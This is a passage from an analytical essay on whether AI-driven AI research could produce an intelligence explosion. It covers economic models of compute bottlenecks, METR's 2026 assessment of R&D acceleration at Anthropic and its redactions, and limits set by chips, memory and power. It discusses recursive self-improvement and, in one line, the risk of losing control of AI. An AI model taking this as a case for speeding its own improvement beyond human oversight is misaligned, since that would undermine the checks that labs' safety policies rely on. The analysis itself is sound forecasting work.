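The equation so far counts only researchers, but chips are needed to run the experiments that test the researchers' ideas as well as to run the researchers themselves. To account for this, R can be calculated from the production function introduced earlier, with researchers and research compute as its two inputs. The table gives the two inputs equal weights and holds compute fixed. Its last column restates, in terms of λ and β, the conditions derived in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025).

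| σ between researchers and compute | Research from ten times the researchers | Research from unlimited researchers | Growth keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | no ceiling | λ is above β |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no ceiling | λ is above 2β |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | β is below zero |
| Near 0 | hardly any gain | hardly any gain | β is below zero |

When σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling. If ideas also get harder to find without limit, growth must eventually slow, whatever λ is. Growth could avoid this only if β were negative, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

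When σ = 1, there is no ceiling, but researchers account for only half of research effort, so λ has to be twice as large as before. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A now lowers the growth rate by 13 percent. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gave compute a weight of two thirds, which cuts the returns by about two thirds and puts them below the threshold. Fixed compute can therefore prevent an intelligence explosion even when it is not strictly a bottleneck.

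### What four firms' choices reveal

Until 2025, people on both sides had to use estimates of σ from other industries. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate it for AI research, using data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

The method infers σ from how firms react to prices. Compute became much cheaper over the decade relative to researchers' pay. The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a firm would use about six times as much compute per employee when the relative price of compute halves, and automated researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

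The alternative version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the firm's best models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a firm could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. Frontier models have grown so quickly that a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though chips have become cheaper. Firms did not respond by replacing experiments with people, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is about zero, having ten times as many researchers would add almost nothing without more experiments.

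Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results in the paper. They point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This counts against the baseline, but the alternative has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so once the regression controls for it, prices can explain only differences in headcount. The near-zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that experiments are a bottleneck.

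The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the firms knows whether it did.

The baseline estimate also has weaknesses. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. During the same years, firms were also buying more compute because they had learned that larger models work better, and the regression could wrongly attribute those purchases to cheaper chips. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks left the results qualitatively similar, but in one check, calculating compute prices differently lowered the baseline estimate of σ to 0.89, below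 one. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the starting speed.

More years of the same data would not fix these problems. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments in which a developer gives research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the number of researchers as well. As a much cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

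### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Tom Davidson had answered the compute objection a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was replying to writers at Epoch AI, who had taken an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. With equal weights on compute and research labor, that value would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, no matter how many researchers were added or how capable they were. Davidson reports that estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

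He thinks a limit below ten times is implausible. AI researchers have told him that with unlimited thinking time they could, for example, design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. A washing machine factory has few such options. He also objects that the manufacturing studies compare places where the ratio of workers to machines varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. These are good reasons to distrust estimates borrowed from manufacturing, but they give less support to his own guess that σ is between about 0.83 and 1 and the limit is 32 times or more.

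Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability and twice as many AI researchers. In this production function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ. Neither input would be a bottleneck, even if the two were strict complements, and the condition for acceleration would again be that λ exceeds β.

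The argument fails if the experiments have to be close to the frontier. Better algorithms make experiments more powerful, but they improve the firm's best model by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments the firm can run does not change. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of these experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over ten years, yet he sees no sign of a slowdown.

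That is a serious problem for anyone who believes σ is near zero. But the progress of those ten years may have depended on growing models. Tadepalli reports a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that depend on scale. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could not count on repeating that progress, and its small experiments might miss the improvements that matter most in large models. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that researchers may have found improvements suited to ever larger models because they were building such models, and that if compute stopped growing they would have reason to look for other kinds.

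Davidson adds that the economic estimates cover only the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers would also become cleverer and faster. The same limitation applies to Whitfill and Wu's data. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every colleague were as good as the best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence for such a large claim, though no better figure seems to exist.

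Overall, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defined it as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute, within a year and on existing hardware. That would take almost 17 doublings in twelve months. In the worked example above, the first ten doublings took more than seven years, even though growth accelerated without limit. A forecaster could therefore reject Davidson's scenario and still expect AI research to speed itself up.

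### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues treat experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks. Automated researchers may lack the judgement to choose worthwhile problems, in which case human researchers remain the bottleneck. Automated researchers also need computing power to run, apart from what any experiments use. High-quality training data may run short, and some improvements help only in training runs larger than a developer can afford.

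A test by METR shows how quickly the returns from running AI researchers for longer can fall. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but nearly stopped finding more after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent. The agents' result comes from a single run on one small model, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is.

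The loop could also accelerate for a while and then stall. If AI can improve only one of two processes needed to train a model, the other limits the overall pace, as checking did in the office example. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", so a real acceleration today could end before it transforms anything.

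They estimate the loop's strength by tracing an improvement through the whole loop. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a given proportional increase in effort has produced about the same proportional gain in efficiency. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent for each point.

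The available evidence suggests a gain of about 9 percent a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that an intermediate model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, and programmers' productivity is only one part of research effort, so the true figure for the period could be well below 9 percent. But this figure is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe recent points have added more than earlier ones.

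Their conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The annual tripling comes from a study published in 2024, but they also list other estimates, including a tenfold gain every year. If that estimate were right and research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues call their result a rough calculation, and it cannot rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future or, with more extreme inputs, one that has already begun.

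### Why capability needs efficiency

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to measuring progress in AI research with a single number, because that would imply that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. He distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

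Suppose a developer has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more. If AI systems become more capable but no more efficient, they can do more kinds of tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. Even when AI can do every task, the developer has the equivalent of at most 1,000 researchers. Now suppose AI keeps becoming more efficient but can never do the last tenth of the tasks. The 100 people can all work on that tenth, but if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, total research can never exceed 100 times what they could have done alone. As ideas keep getting harder to find, either limit eventually ends the acceleration.

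An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware therefore requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli expresses each as a return that has to exceed one. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff. AI has become about 2.5 times more efficient a year at a given level of performance, while staff at the leading developers has grown by a factor of about 2.4, which gives a return of 1.07. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability.

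The capability figure is based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. Tadepalli calculates that each time this length doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. The calculation assumes that research tasks have the same mix of lengths as the 96 test tasks he used to fit his curve. METR assembled those tasks to test AI systems, and they may be a poor sample of what researchers do.

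Efficiency is closer to the threshold, and estimates of its return differ by a factor of more than ten. The prices of openly available models suggest that the computation needed for a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, which would put the return at about 1.4. Counting only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale would put it at about 0.1. When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. In his model, a government could prevent an explosion by holding efficiency returns at or below one. At his central estimate, that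 would require a cut of about 6 percent, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

Tadepalli's central estimate is just above the threshold and Cunningham and colleagues' is clearly below it, but the two estimates cover different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has recently helped researchers who still do much of the work themselves, while Tadepalli calculates where the loop would end up if past rates of progress continued until AI did nearly all the work. A loop that is too weak today could still become self-sustaining later.

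Tadepalli acknowledges that his model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. If experiments are another complement, the loop can continue only if the compute needed per experiment also falls fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. On Davidson's account, better algorithms would achieve this. But if useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, better algorithms would not be enough, and AI research could stall on fixed hardware even if both of Tadepalli's returns were well above one.

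## How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the estimates in the previous section came from people who had to guess what was happening inside AI companies. In 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organisation, study its records for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports their conclusions.

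According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models. They did see those models' scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them. These dates are a better guide than public release dates, because a model can help build its successor before its public release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026.

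### How METR arrived at a doubling

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that Cunningham and colleagues used. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Any such index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would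 make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

The team's overall judgement draws on more than the index. Most of its members, though not all, concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely, because diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute should have prevented one unless other inputs grew remarkably. Other forecasters had expected less too. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

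METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so compute cannot explain the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 percent of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

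If the company's pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of that rise, AI would account for 0.8 of the current pace of 2, or 40 percent of current progress. Without AI's help, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. Readers could easily mistake "80 percent of the acceleration" for 80 percent of the progress, which would be twice as much.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one, but has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

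Even if the finding is right, it only partly settles the argument about research compute. Davidson and his critics disagree about what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, whereas Anthropic's stock was growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the ordinary growth continued throughout the period, and the earlier pace of progress had depended on it too. The evidence suggests that a company can speed up its research with AI while its compute keeps growing, but nobody has yet observed what happens when the compute stops growing.

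### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and indicate which conclusions depended on the missing material. According to Bot Mutiny, the omissions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of the bottlenecks. Outsiders can follow the reasoning behind the figure of 1.9, but the 80 percent figure and the finding about bottlenecks are much harder to assess because both are judgements that rest partly on evidence outsiders can't see.

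Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason matters to anyone worried about the pace of AI, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence of acceleration, especially the most alarming evidence. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable.

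METR was not paid for the work, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

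Anthropic's earlier public statements gave lower figures. In its risk report of August 2026, the company called the gain from AI significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its tests, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 supersedes that estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains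 that it is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic has not released.

Small differences between these estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy depends on them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November assessment and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". When a threshold is about two and reasonable estimates range from 1.3 to 3, the company can cross it without anyone being able to prove that it has.

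METR lists reasons why its estimate may be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index consists largely of tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The estimate may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

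### Why twelve times the productivity is not twelve times the progress

Anthropic's employees report a much larger change than the index shows. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. If progress had sped up by the same factor of 12, Anthropic would have made twelve years' worth of progress in a year.

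METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and its own trials show how hard productivity is to measure. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20 percent slower in the first half of 2025. A second trial, begun that August with newer tools, produced no reliable estimate. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the sample was missing the people likely to gain most. The earlier slowdown is no guide to the tools of late 2026, but the best method for checking what people say about their own productivity stopped giving reliable results just as their claims became interesting. METR (2026) had already told Anthropic in May that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly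 because it was small and partly because people answer such questions badly.

Even if every employee had answered accurately, there would still be a gap between 12 and 2 to explain. It arises partly because people tend to think of the work AI does for them, which at a software company is mostly coding. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of each day writing code and half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, what used to be a day's work now takes 1/24 + 1/2 of a day. The researcher gets about 1.85 times as much done, and even instant coding would raise that only to 2.

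Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses the same division of the job to argue that the gain is nevertheless large. He starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. He agrees that this does not mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. But if each piece of research needed a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, researchers freed from coding could spend the whole day on the other half of the job. That would double the research they finished and the code they needed, so they would have no use for eight times as much code. Because they did produce that much, Kwa's argument suggests that code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs five quick experiments instead of spending a week thinking about which one to choose.

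Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces. The production function from the first section gives a similar estimate. If coding was half the job and σ is one, writing eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding was a quarter of the job, the multiplier is about 1.7.

Kwa's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as before and that AI does not pad the code out. When writing code takes very little effort, people write things that were not worth writing before. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader described a team that can now test product ideas much faster but finds good ones about as often as before. In that case, the extra code would reflect easier coding and very little extra progress. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him. His conclusion is about as strong as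 the evidence for the value of the code, which nobody outside the company can inspect.

When each researcher gets more work done, the company's progress does not speed up by as much, either. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Those experiments still have to wait for chips, and many will repeat what a colleague has tried or lead nowhere.

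The model of research in the previous section shows how much this can matter. If the polls are taken literally, Anthropic has the equivalent of 12 times as many researchers. If researchers and compute have equal weight, σ between them is one and the stock of compute is fixed, research effort rises by √12, or about 3.5 times. If duplication then reduces the gain, with λ at one half, the pace of progress rises by √3.5, or about 1.9 times. This matches METR's estimate only by luck, because nobody knows the true values. But with ordinary values for compute and duplication, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity only about doubles the company's pace of progress, so the polls and the index need not contradict each other.

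### A single step or a rising series

After the pace of progress doubles, it may slow down again, stay the same or keep rising. The table measures progress in years at the rate before the doubling.

| What happens after the first year | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old pace returns | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The new pace lasts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The pace doubles again every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

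The three rows are identical at the end of the first year, and Anthropic's acceleration is about a year old. The scores of the unreleased models give some reason to doubt the top row. thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models score too high to fit that pattern, and METR also found a lasting change more plausible once it included them. But there are few of these models and they cover only a few months, so their scores are not enough to tell the second row from the third.

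AI has accelerated before without any sign of a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, an increase almost as large as the one METR found at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it compared. The April 2024 change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A good new method can therefore almost double the pace by itself. Arguing for the third row requires evidence that AI caused the latest doubling and that better AI will cause the next.

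METR's 80 percent is such evidence, but it does not imply the third row. Suppose AI accounts for 40 percent of current progress, as calculated above, and that this comes from a feedback loop of constant strength, in which each unit of progress makes research productive enough to yield another 0.4 units. Those 0.4 units yield 0.16 more, and so on, so the total, 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, approaches 1.67. Progress would be 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI, and would stay at that pace. The feedback sustains itself only if each unit yields at least one more, so the loop would have to become 2.5 times stronger.

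The same sum can be done for the whole of METR's range, if AI always accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration.

| Present pace, relative to the old one | Pace without AI's help | AI's share of progress | Strength the loop still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 18% | 5.4 times the present |
| 2 | 1.2 | 40% | 2.5 times the present |
| 3 | 1.4 | 53% | 1.9 times the present |

This is a rough guide. The loop is stronger than the table implies if the pace is still climbing towards its new level, and weaker if AI tools gave Anthropic a one-time boost.

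Ramez Naam argued in two essays, published in September and October 2026, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means strength in this sense, he agrees with the first row of the table and disagrees with the other two. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the index raises research effort by about 9 percent, when roughly 15 percent is needed, so the loop falls short by less than a factor of two. They suspect that this estimate overstates the loop's strength. Their method would give Naam's figure if AI had raised research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the period in which Anthropic's engineers reported a factor of four.

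Naam and METR disagree about how much AI contributes to AI research today. They don't disagree about whether a doubled pace amounts to an intelligence explosion, since a feedback loop well below the threshold for an explosion can double the pace. METR's lower bound of 1.3 is compatible with Naam's claim, but its central estimate is not. METR had the better evidence but can't show most of it, and it relied on a guess for the number that matters most here.

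Naam also argues that running many AI agents in parallel brings steeply diminishing returns, which means a low λ in the model from the previous section. Ten times as many agents would make research 2.5 times as fast if λ is 0.4, but only 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.2. One reason to expect a low λ is that copies of a single model were trained on the same data, so they are likely to produce the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The argument applies less to better models, because a laboratory that replaces a thousand average researchers with a thousand excellent ones has not added any parallel workers. Anthropic got both more agents and better ones during the year, so METR's result does not show which helped.

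thezvi goes to the opposite extreme and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He lists ways in which this could fail, among them wrong estimates and undiscovered bottlenecks. The extrapolation also takes for granted the third row of the first table, in which the pace itself keeps doubling, and a single year at the new pace cannot establish that.

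The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in November 2026 that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Their finding concerns progress per dollar and METR's concerns progress per year, so both can be true. If a developer triples its spending and its pace doubles, progress is faster but each unit costs one and a half times as much. METR's remark that it saw no strong diminishing returns is harder to reconcile with rising costs, though it doesn't rule out mild ones. The loop can sustain itself without ever-larger budgets only if better AI lowers the cost of research faster than the growing difficulty of finding ideas raises it. Rising costs suggest that this has not happened yet.

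### Whether AI can do the research by itself

This acceleration has come mainly from AI that helps people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI working on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although they saw early signs that this could change soon. As long as people choose the problems and judge the results, their time limits how much AI can speed up research, because a better assistant can only take over the rest of the work.

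Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without that human judgement. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be strict judges of a rival paper on their own question. Anthropic has also trained several stronger models since then. Still, the result fits what METR heard four months later, in that the agents could do the engineering that takes up most of a programmer's day but fell short on the judgement that makes research worth reading. The result is also consistent with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because the researchers there supply the judgement themselves.

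The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers the doubt about judgement by arguing that AI research can be checked in the way mathematics can. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can mark the answer, because a developer can then train a model on millions of attempts without needing people to grade them. Much of AI research can be marked this way, since a computer can measure whether a change to a training method lowers the model's error for the same amount of compute. A system trained on such feedback might acquire good judgement about experiments without being able to explain it, much as a chess program does about positions.

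He is right about a large part of the work. If he is right about most of it, METR's index is less misleading than its bias towards easily graded tasks suggests, because those tasks would be the ones that matter for the loop. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on a different kind of work, in which experts had to judge whether a paper was good. To build a better model, a developer needs changes that work, whether or not they would make a good paper.

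But checking a result in AI research takes far more compute than checking one in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof with very little compute, so a system can attempt a million proofs and keep the few that succeed. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, perhaps one close to the frontier in size. Even when checks take little compute, progress can stall. The agents in METR's NanoGPT test had a clear score to improve on a small model, but they soon ran short of improvements. Patel's argument weakens the case that human judgement will hold back automated research, but it leaves research compute as the more likely constraint, because every check requires it.

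## Money, chips and electricity as limits on development

Developers buying or renting compute for research compete with everyone else who wants chips, memory and electricity. When demand exceeds supply, prices rise until some buyers drop out, and a given budget pays for less training. But high prices also reward anyone who builds another factory or finds a way to use fewer chips.

Citrini Research described a scenario in which AI displaces workers, their spending falls, and firms cut more jobs in a spiral with "no natural brake". The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that there is a brake and "it's called prices." When AI makes a service cheap, he argued, customers buy more of it and have money left for other things.

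Albrecht was writing about unemployment, but economists at Citadel Securities have applied similar reasoning to computing power. According to an opinion piece on GeekWire, they argue that if firms rushed to automate everything at once, the rush would drive up the price of compute until paying a person was cheaper, and automation would stop.

Rising prices for computing power would restrain AI research least. Suppose $10 of computing power can do an hour of either a clerk's work, which costs $30, or an AI researcher's, which costs $300. If the price of computing power triples, replacing the clerk no longer saves money, but the price would have to rise thirtyfold before the same was true of the researcher. A shortage could therefore slow the use of AI in offices long before it slowed the automation of AI research. Albrecht also allows for exceptions with self-reinforcing feedback, such as when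 growth produces savings that pay for more growth. AI that improves AI could be another.

### Memory, power and the rewards for supplying them

Memory is the clearest current shortage. SK Hynix, a South Korean manufacturer, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. In TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, the company explains that the most advanced processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build. SK Hynix gains if customers expect a long shortage, but its customers are acting as if they do expect one. Long-term contracts already cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

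*SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, gives the company's operating profit as 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 80 percent. The growth rates in the report imply that sales more than quadrupled in a year while operating costs rose by only about 60 percent. Higher prices probably account for most of that difference. Makers of computers and phones also pay those prices, and they have less to gain from each chip than AI developers do.

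The profits also help pay for new supply. SK Hynix expects to invest much more in 2027, and its subsidiary Solidigm is discussing a $45 billion plant in the United States. None of this will produce much memory soon. A shortage that lasts until 2030 would seriously weaken forecasts of an intelligence explosion by 2028 that depend on far more chips, but it would have little bearing on the risk of losing control of AI in the 2040s.

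Electricity poses a similar timing problem. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* reports that the cloud company Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years, about as much power as five million American homes use. Power lines and grid connections can take longer to build than the data centre they serve. A developer can install its own generators, usually at a higher cost, so money can shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

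Companies cannot always get capacity on time, even when they have the money to pay for it. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for the year because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Even so, the four largest spenders now plan to invest much more in 2026 than they planned in January, according to their forecasts, compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

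| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of the increase pays for more expensive memory, so computing capacity is growing more slowly than spending.

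High prices also encourage developers to get more from each chip. If the price of computing power rises by 50 percent and a developer's budget stays the same, the developer can buy only two thirds as much, but better algorithms may more than make up for the loss. The estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier range from about 9 percent a year, counting only improvements that do not depend on scale, to tenfold a year.

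| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the same budget achieves, if prices are unchanged | If prices rise by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.09 times as much | 0.73 times as much |
| Threefold | 3 times | 2 times |
| Tenfold | 10 times | 6.7 times |

The price rise reverses a year's progress in the first row but only slows progress in the other two. Greater efficiency won't necessarily end the shortage, because firms that can do more with each chip may want more chips.

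### How developers pay for the next model

A developer can finance its next model from sales, by borrowing or by selling shares. Its sales revenue depends on how long it can offer something that rivals can't. Those rivals include open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run it. If an open-weight model is equally good, many firms can offer it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it.

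Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion a month, half of which pays for running it. The developer recovers its investment after six months. If an equally good open-weight model appears after nine months, the developer has $3 billion towards its next model. If one appears after three months and competition then eliminates the profit, the developer is $3 billion short. Open-weight models have generally followed the leading closed ones by months, not years, so the length of that lag matters a great deal. (Customers don't all switch at once, of course, and a leading developer will try to release something better before they do.)

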